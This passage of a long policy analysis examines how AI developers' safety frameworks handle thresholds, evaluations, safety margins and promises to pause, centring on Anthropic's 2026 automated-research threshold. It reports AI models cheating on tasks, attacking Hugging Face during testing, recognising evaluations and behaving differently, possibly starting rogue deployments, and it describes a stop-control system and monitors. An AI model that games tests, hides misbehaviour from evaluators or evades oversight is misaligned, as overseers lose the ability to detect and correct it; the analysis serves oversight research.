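| Delayed internal deployment | Staff's use of the new model | Training, use of older models | Yes, at one stage |
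| Halted training run | Further training of one model | Other runs, use of existing models | Yes, for one model |
| Halt to all larger training | Every run above a stated size or ability | Smaller runs, use of existing models | Yes; the usual meaning of "pause" in 2023 |
| Withdrawal of a released model | Customers' use of that model | Training of its successors | Yes, if the model can return on a stated condition |

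Restricting a model's release can prevent useful work even though development continues. OpenAI limited access to the most powerful cyber abilities of its model Astra and acknowledged that this would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Protecting model weights can hold up a lot of development or none. A company can usually improve its security while it trains, but when Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026, training had to wait for the security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

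A developer can also delay only part of a model's internal deployment. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic postponed a model's full internal deployment but kept it in limited internal use during testing. The company therefore gets some benefit from the model, and takes on some risk, before the tests are finished.

To halt a training run, a developer also needs a way to carry out the decision quickly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes the system OpenAI has built for this. Before a model in the research systems produces an answer, the software running it must get permission from a central service, which denies it once someone has stopped the task. Another model monitors each frontier training run and can stop it on its own. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop.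 If the service breaks down, requests to the models fail until it recovers. At the time of the report, this protection against a breakdown covered frontier research, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

None of the five frameworks clearly requires a halt to all larger training. OpenAI's would if "further development" had its broadest meaning. The shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 come closer to requiring one. OpenAI wants the first threshold to prioritise monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat.

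Withdrawing a released model comes last because customers already rely on it, but withdrawal may slow development less than halting a single training run. It also doesn't stop anyone from using stolen copies.

Even the mildest responses can cause a pause if they are late. Suppose that a safeguard takes *s* months to prepare and that the developer starts work on it *w* months before the model is otherwise ready. If release has to wait for the safeguard, the delay is

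max(0, *s* − *w*) months.

If safeguards take six months to build, a developer that starts eight months before the planned release loses no time, but one that starts two months before has to delay the release by four months. A rule against releasing a model without safeguards therefore requires a pause in release whenever the safeguards are late, although a well-prepared company may never have to pause. Training, however, can continue at OpenAI's High level no matter how late the misuse safeguards are.

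### Thresholds crossed without a halt

In October 2024, seven months before it first used the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its plans for them. Classifiers would check both the user's request and the model's answer, updating their score as the model wrote so that they could intervene before it finished. Other models would review conversations afterwards. A small model might scan them first and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Employees would need approval from colleagues to access the model's weights, and the company might plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

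Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4 under them on 22 May 2025. Tighter filters applied to questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but other uses and the training of new models continued much as before.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security was supposed to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the protections would have met the earlier standard, so it is hard to say how ready they were.

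OpenAI took a similar course in biology. By its own later account, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold. In July, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI still launched the agent, with stricter refusals and closer monitoring on biological questions, and released a stronger model, GPT-5, in August.

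In February 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, classified it as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company's models and again a precaution. OpenAI tightened restrictions on risky cyber requests from ordinary users and let security professionals apply for fuller access. It released this model too and kept training stronger ones. Within seven months, it had classified Astra as Critical.

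Crossing the lower weapons threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1, had become almost routine by the time the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. It now believed that Opus 5.5 had. Its planned response was to keep up protections of a kind it had used since May 2025, so the finding did not call for any new restriction on users, and the release went ahead.

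### Why none of these crossings led to a halt

The companies can say that no halt was necessary because the safeguards were ready, and their preparations support this. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. Anthropic had published its plans months ahead. If developers prepare early enough, they do not need to pause when a model crosses a threshold. This defence is reasonable when the danger is misuse by customers, since a customer of Claude or ChatGPT can reach the dangerous ability only through the company's filters.

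The record is weaker evidence than it seems because the company also decides when a threshold counts as crossed. In each of these cases, the developer announced the finding when it launched a model whose safeguards it considered adequate. Outsiders cannot tell from these announcements whether an earlier version had crossed the threshold inside the company before the safeguards were finished. Treating a model as High without definitive evidence is cautious, but it also lets a developer declare the threshold crossed at a convenient time.

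The texts suggest that a pause would be rare even if the safeguards were late. Anthropic's planned responses don't include one. OpenAI's advisers look for the least disruptive remedy, and the company can avoid the halt required at the Critical level by preparing in advance. OpenAI started rewriting its framework just as its models came near that level, which looks bad, but what it has announced since is mostly stricter than the old text.

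The cases where a developer thought its safeguards were not good enough are more telling. Sambad English reported that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it considered necessary. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work. Both companies were evidently willing to delay a release. But Anthropic's planned responses to a crossed threshold did not require its delay, so the decision is better evidence of the company's judgement in November than of what its policy would make it do under pressure.

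The argument from readiness is also weaker for dangers that arise before release. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. The models were in a test environment, where those safeguards had not stopped them. At the High level, OpenAI's framework does not require safeguards against misuse until release, and the attack happened before then.

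## Whether tests raise the alarm early enough

OpenAI was still evaluating its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so acting on the results could not have prevented the attack. Other tests finish in time but miss the danger. Even an accurate test can come too late if models improve quickly and development takes a long time to stop.

### How a test can miss the danger

A dangerous ability may go unnoticed because nobody is testing for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that could dramatically speed up work in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company currently tests for this ability only in AI research. Its reasons are that current models are probably strongest there, that the ability is easier to measure, and that faster progress in AI would soon bring on the other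 dangers. These priorities are sensible, but the tests would miss a model that sped up weapons research first.

Testers can also miss a danger by looking only for an extreme form of it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that this argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. A test of whether a model can replace a whole research team would not detect a model that doubles the team's speed.

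Testers can miss an ability if they don't draw out a model's best performance. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, often does better when someone spends more on running it. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their own models as ordinary users do. An outside tester with an ordinary budget could easily miss abilities that a company's staff see every day. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test.

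On a saturated test, models already score close to the maximum, so further gains in ability hardly show. In November 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that this was happening to all of Anthropic's tests of AI research, according to the company's system card. A LessWrong user, wunan, reposted his comments in a discussion of Claude Opus 4.5. In an Anthropic survey, the heaviest users of its models reported a median doubling of their productivity, but Wijk suspected that they were exaggerating. METR had similar doubts about the February report's survey, which had a small sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". When a test saturates, a developer may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as surveys, just as its models are becoming more dangerous.

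METR tries to avoid saturation by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The result depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* lists the model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

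The problem had worsened by June 2026, when METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a developer had set its alarm at 40 hours, the same test could have led it to carry on or to stop, depending on the scoring.

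### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it otherwise would. METR researchers had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. The researchers reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. In its policy, Anthropic expects to keep showing that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

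Testers can miss misbehaviour if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of tests, testers will see it misbehave only 3% of the time. They would probably still notice, since the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 tests is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If the model recognises 95% of tests, the rate testers see falls to 0.5%, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 tests rises to about 61%. Running more tests helps unless the model recognises all of them.

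### Danger before the test

Even a perfect test of a finished product can't prevent harm that happens earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they used in their own work. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one.

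A test just before release would come too late for that danger, because companies may use a model long before they release it. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were already reporting large productivity gains from its most capable internal model. Developers therefore need to test for this danger during training and before internal deployment.

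### How wide the safety margin has to be

Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months, that testers run their test every *T* months, and that stopping takes *R* months after the alarm. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level on one test. Development then continues for *T* months until the next test, and for another *R* months while the developer stops. During that time, ability grows by a factor of

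2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*).

If *D* is the dangerous level, the alarm level *L* can therefore be no higher than

*L* = *D* / 2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*).

With *d* = 4, *T* = 6 and *R* = 3, the factor is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, the alarm threshold has to be set at tasks that take about 21 hours.

METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but later found that those of recent models doubled about every three and a half months. The table gives the factor for several values of *d* and *R*, assuming a test every six months.

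| Months needed to stop (*R*) | *d* = 7 | *d* = 4 | *d* = 3.5 | *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 23 |
| 12 | 5.9 | 23 | 35 | 512 |
| 24 | 20 | 181 | 380 | about 33,000 |

An alarm that gives a company enough time to stop may come far too late for governments. If ability doubles every four months, a company that halts its own training run within a month needs a margin of 3.4. If governments need 24 months to organise a halt, as in the earlier example, the margin has to be 181, and the alarm for a danger at 100 hours has to sound when ability reaches about 33 minutes. At that point, few governments would believe the danger was real. This is Otto's timing argument in numbers. Organising the halt in advance would make *R* much smaller.

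More frequent testing has limited benefit. With monthly tests and three months to stop, the margin falls from 4.8 to 2.0. Even continuous testing would leave it at 1.7, because ability keeps growing until the developer has stopped.

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but a new training run may produce a sudden jump. If a new model is four times as capable as the one before, it can go from below the alarm level to the dangerous level between tests. Testing finished models more often wouldn't prevent this, but testing during the training run would help.

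The formula also works only if testers can measure ability reliably. If a test may understate ability by a factor of *e*, the margin has to be *e* times as wide. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times its lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Multiplying 24 by 4.8 gives a margin of about 114. For a danger at 100 hours, the alarm would then have to go off at about 53 minutes, a level Claude Opus 4.5 passed in 2025. A developer that insisted on that margin would have stopped already, and its policy would be hard to distinguish from an unconditional pause.

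Anthropic's original policy set a fixed sixfold buffer in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If that measure doubled every four months, the buffer would cover about ten months of progress. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to set one. That was fair, since nobody knew how effective computing power translated into dangerous abilities. But without a stated buffer, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's alarms leave it enough time to stop.

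### A threshold for the speed of progress

The margin also has to grow if AI speeds up AI research. If progress becomes twice as fast, *d* halves and the factor in the formula is squared, so a margin of 4.8 becomes about 23. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect a change of this size.

A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, roughly two years' progress in one, and automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, is plausibly responsible for much of it.

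Anthropic has made this condition stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, required only that progress be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, from July, also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index and the fastest past rate were 12, the threshold would rise from 20 points a year to 24. The trend also used to count if it "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely.

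There are good reasons for both changes, although it looks bad to tighten the definition of an alarm shortly before it might sound. Almost any acceleration could lead to more, and comparing progress with an unusually slow period would make an ordinary recovery look dramatic.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

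In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to make discoveries three times as fast. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery in a simple economic model is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with the same computing power then requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. She thinks the figure may now be around ten, because the easiest improvements are used up sooner when research goes faster.

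If she is right, this alarm will not sound until researchers are working several times faster. An alarm based on researchers' speed would sound earlier, but their speed is hard to measure. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day, but colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff put the gain at about twelvefold in informal polls in October, which METR considered very weak evidence.

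Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding responses. Such thresholds would suit these noisy indicators because a false alarm would be less disruptive.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR studied the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

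The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

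METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

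Even with METR's main method, the interval includes the doubling that would trigger Anthropic's alarm. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to fall below about 1.4 to rule out a doubling, or rise above about 2.5 to establish one. Between those values, the index would leave Anthropic in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone.

METR had other evidence, but the public can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is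 a serious one for anyone worried about acceleration, but outsiders still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

### Whether the threshold was crossed

Anthropic decided on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, after months of estimates just below it. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

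METR reviewed both versions of Anthropic's risk report. It calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

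In September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi recalls that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. When METR published its findings in November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was speaking for herself and had not seen the unredacted report.

| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Basis | Threshold crossed? |
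|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Acceleration below a factor of two | No |
| September | Anthropic, on Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling | No |
| 5 November | METR, looking back to 15 July | Private data, including a figure of 1.97 | Plausibly |
| 6 November | Cotra | METR's public report | Yes |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Assessment of that model | No, but uncertain |
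| 10 November | Anthropic, as a company | Future models and overall rate of progress | Yes |

Anthropic's last two judgements are compatible because the policy lets it count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner quotes a filing for the company's stock market flotation, in which it explained that it based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". However, the filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

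Forecasting makes sense because test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is over. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that such a delay had already occurred.

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, its decision came almost four months late. In that time, ability could double once at the usual pace, or nearly twice at the accelerated pace. If only its future models will cross the threshold, the alarm was early. We can't tell from the public evidence which is right.

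### What followed the decision

The decision didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. In its filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. Under its policy for this threshold, AI systems would search the fuller logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and the company would do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic also plans to look more systematically for signs of misalignment in Claude. Its testers are supposed to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined.

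At the end of November, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and its 14-day wait. The wait addresses the danger this threshold covers, since Amodei, according to UNN, wanted to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The policy required neither measure. The decision of 10 November may have influenced both, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

### What imperfect tests still catch

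A defender of evaluations can point out that the warning came before any catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. A warning that comes a few months late may still be useful if Anthropic set the threshold far enough below the level of real danger.

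Testers can also combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's February Risk Report concluded that the risk was very low. METR thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But METR agreed because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so.

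A safety case organises this kind of reasoning by breaking the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, setting out the evidence for each and noting any gaps. Reilly Haskins and colleagues did something similar for a monitor that METR built to block dangerous actions by agents during evaluations. They listed the claims that had to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each and the remaining gaps. Setting out the argument this way makes it easier to see when a conclusion depends on a single doubtful test.

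The benefit of running several tests depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of three tests has a 0.6 chance of detecting a danger. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. Now suppose there is also a 0.2 chance that the model recognises all three tests and hides the danger in each. The chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75. Adding more tests of the same kind could not raise it above 0.8, because there would still be a 0.2 chance that the model recognises them all.

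Evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test could raise it further. METR's study of Anthropic used staffing data, records of computing power and interviews, which a model doesn't change by recognising a test. This advantage may not last, because Anthropic's policy warns that once AI has automated much of the research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. The policy recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

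## Whether a company's promise to stop binds it

When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, its policy did not require it to stop anything. In February of that year, it had dropped its promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. People had generally taken that promise to mean that at this threshold Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Holden Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

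### How the promise changed

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels in the first version of its policy, published in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. According to GovAI, the policy made one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely.

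In October 2024, Anthropic left the promise in place but changed what would trigger it. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. The second version made this ability a checkpoint, which would require more tests and faster preparation but not automatically stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought the ability, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards.

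The same revision let six months' worth of improvements to a model build up between full rounds of testing, instead of three. Anthropic had found that frequent testing took up time its staff could have spent improving the tests. This is a fair reason, but less frequent testing requires a wider safety margin. If ability doubles every four months and stopping takes three months, the margin rises from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 4.8. Some of the other changes were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, and it now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold instead of relying on a fixed list of tests.

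The second version also had a much broader exception, stated only in a footnote, which made the promise to pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

In March 2025, Anthropic gave up another part of the original policy. It had promised that by the time it reached the third safety level, ASL-3, it would define the fourth, including tests that would warn of a model approaching it. It now thought that dangerous abilities did not fit neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published the warning tests. The journalist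 Garrison Lovely pointed this out in his newsletter, Obsolete, on the day of the release, and a spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated. A promise to stop before the next level is hard to apply if nobody has worked out how to recognise that level.

In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. In that month's version of the policy, Anthropic still called it a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

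Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The default when Anthropic knows little about its competitors has changed from stopping to carrying on.

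None of the next four revisions restored the promise. In April, Anthropic stated explicitly that it might still pause in cases the policy didn't cover. Later that month, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it reduced the requirement for sharing the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

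### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise was that the risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

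When Anthropic announced the new version, it added that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later levels. It cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

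RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on the argument. He said Amodei has repeatedly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 15% to 25%. He therefore assumed, for illustration, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. If Anthropic stopped and another company took its place, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points, so he concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. The 60% is his own illustrative figure, and Anthropic has not endorsed it.

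These figures don't count against a joint stop. If every developer stopped, nobody would take Anthropic's place, and they could all use the time to make their models safer. If this raised the chance of a good outcome to 90% (an invented figure), a joint stop would be better than Anthropic continuing. It is therefore consistent for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

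Stopping alone might also persuade others to stop. GovAI thought that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred action on the collective problem. If Anthropic's halt led to a joint stop with probability *s*, the chance of a good outcome would be

0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*),

which is more than 0.8 only if *s* is more than two-thirds. Karnofsky thinks the chance is much lower at present. He expects that some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look deluded while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that a company is more persuasive when it proposes a halt from the front of the race.

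The argument is weaker against a short stop, because a delay of a few weeks may not cost Anthropic the lead. Suppose that it has an even chance of leading, so that the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. A delay lowers its chance of leading to 0.4 but gives it time for safety work, which adds *g* to the chance of a good outcome if it does lead. The overall chance becomes

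0.4 × (0.8 + *g*) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 + 0.4*g*.

The delay is worthwhile if *g* is more than 0.05, that is, if the safety work raises the 80% to more than 85%.

All these results depend on how much safer the developer thinks it is than its competitors. Another commenter, Afterimage, guessed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe below 1% if his own company reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. If the developer's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% instead of 80%, the short delay is never worthwhile, because safety work can add at most one point. But Anthropic did delay its next model in November 2026. Its leaders are probably less confident than Afterimage supposed, or else they thought the delay would reduce their lead only slightly. The second explanation is plausible because, as RogerDearnaley noted, OpenAI also had to slow down by about as much.

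If Anthropic is no safer than its competitors, however, its stopping alone wouldn't make the world less safe. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of whether it is safer. OpenAI's leaders could put their own company in Anthropic's place, use the same percentages and also decide to keep going. The two companies can't both be right that the world is safer with their own company in front.

One critic of the rewrite argued that a developer's caution lies in how it behaves, so a careful company that moves as fast as it can to keep up with a careless one is no longer careful. In the example, if racing lowers Anthropic's 80% to 65%, stopping can lose at most five points. The collective-action argument is sound only while Anthropic can race and still be much safer than the others.

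GovAI agreed that the problem was real but thought Anthropic should, by its own logic, have pushed harder for regulation. Mathur reported that Amodei has since called for regulators who can block training.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. When Anthropic raised that threshold in 2026, it also postponed when these two promises take effect.

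The first promise applies when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If its nearest competitor is four months behind and keeps working, the promised delay can last four months at most, whether or not the model is safe by then. Amodei has written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead for the promise to apply.

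The second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. The evidence must show that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge that level, and will delay its own work until it does.

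The third promise covers individual safeguards at any level of capability. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

| Competitors' position | Does Anthropic promise to delay a highly capable model? |
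|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of these are careful | Yes, until its protections match theirs |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one of these is careless | No |
| Anthropic has little evidence either way | Probably not, since both promises require clear or strong evidence |

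One careless competitor close to the front is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Anthropic describes this situation in its collective-action argument, and it is arguably the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the promises don't apply.

Anthropic itself judges whether each condition holds. It admits it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. Outsiders must review a Risk Report covering a highly capable model if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They can criticise the company's reasoning in public but can't overrule the company. They receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the company may have acted before they respond.

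The November 2026 decision may have brought the first two promises into force. The first covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", but an outsider can't tell whether the undated future models in the filing Zinner quotes count as imminent. Even if they do, a delay would depend on Anthropic's view of its competitors.

Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a way of signalling Anthropic's intentions and thinks it can do little good or harm. He opposed a stricter rule, such as one requiring Anthropic to pause unless it could show that its competitors were careless, because Anthropic often cannot find out what its competitors are doing. The rule might then force it into a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He thinks the promises could do more to prevent a race if every major developer made similar ones and showed the others its safety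 work.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for competitors

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's old policy. Under it, OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place by default. It can relax them because of a careless competitor only after confirming what the competitor has done, and it must still keep them more protective than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in its 2025 framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. Whether Google DeepMind follows its own framework may therefore depend on what other developers do. It did not specify how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much.

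As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only partway in response to a careless competitor. But the clause governs only safeguards, which a developer can relax or keep without ever pausing development. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

### What Anthropic had committed to

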